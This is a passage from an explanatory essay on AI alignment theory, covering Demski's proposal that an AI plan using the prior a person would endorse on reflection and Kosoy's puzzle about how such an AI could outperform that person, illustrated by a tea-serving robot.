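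The obvious objection is that human beliefs are too poor to plan with. If the woman were certain about saucers, the robot would keep covering her tea however many cups went cold. One reader of an earlier post by Demski said he really didn't want an AI that worked like that. Demski agrees that people's actual beliefs are badly flawed. He means the prior people would endorse on reflection, which designers couldn't simply read off from behaviour or the brain.

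This reply makes the proposal much more attractive but also harder to carry out. Nobody has observed the prior the woman would endorse on reflection, and different ways of reflecting might lead her to different ones. This hardly matters for saucers, since a few thermometer readings outweigh almost any reasonable prior. It matters more for the cup she leaves out for the ghosts, which is worth brewing under her beliefs but not under the robot's. Demski thinks an AI should learn how people would want to handle such cases, since people have long experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist.

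In *The Pointers Problem*, his own essay on the subject, he also mentions a weaker requirement, that people expect the AI's policy to have good results. They could then approve of the policy without believing that the AI tracks the truth about everything they value. After enough hot cups, the woman might approve of the flask in this way without ever giving up on saucers.

### Kosoy's puzzle

Kosoy agrees that the AI should use the person's prior, because running the AI should be rational from that person's point of view. But she finds it puzzling how such an AI could do better than the person. To infer someone's prior and utility function from behaviour, an observer has to assume that the person acts nearly optimally given both, which seems to leave an AI with the same prior and utility function no room to improve.

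Kosoy answers that the AI can have different observations and actions. The tea robot has a thermometer and can check cups while the woman is out, so it reaches better conclusions from the same starting point. She admits that this may seem unsatisfying at first, because people expect an AI to be cleverer than they are, not just better equipped. But she replies that a programmable computer can count as equipment too. In a framework she calls Turing reinforcement learning, an agent can run programs and observe their output. This in effect lets it consider more hypotheses about the world, so being cleverer becomes a special case of having better equipment.

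The puzzle is less pressing for real people, whose actions aren't close to optimal. If the woman washes a cup without thinking about how fast her tea cools, a robot with the same beliefs could do better just by taking the cooling into account, as long as it didn't conclude from her oversight that she likes washing up.
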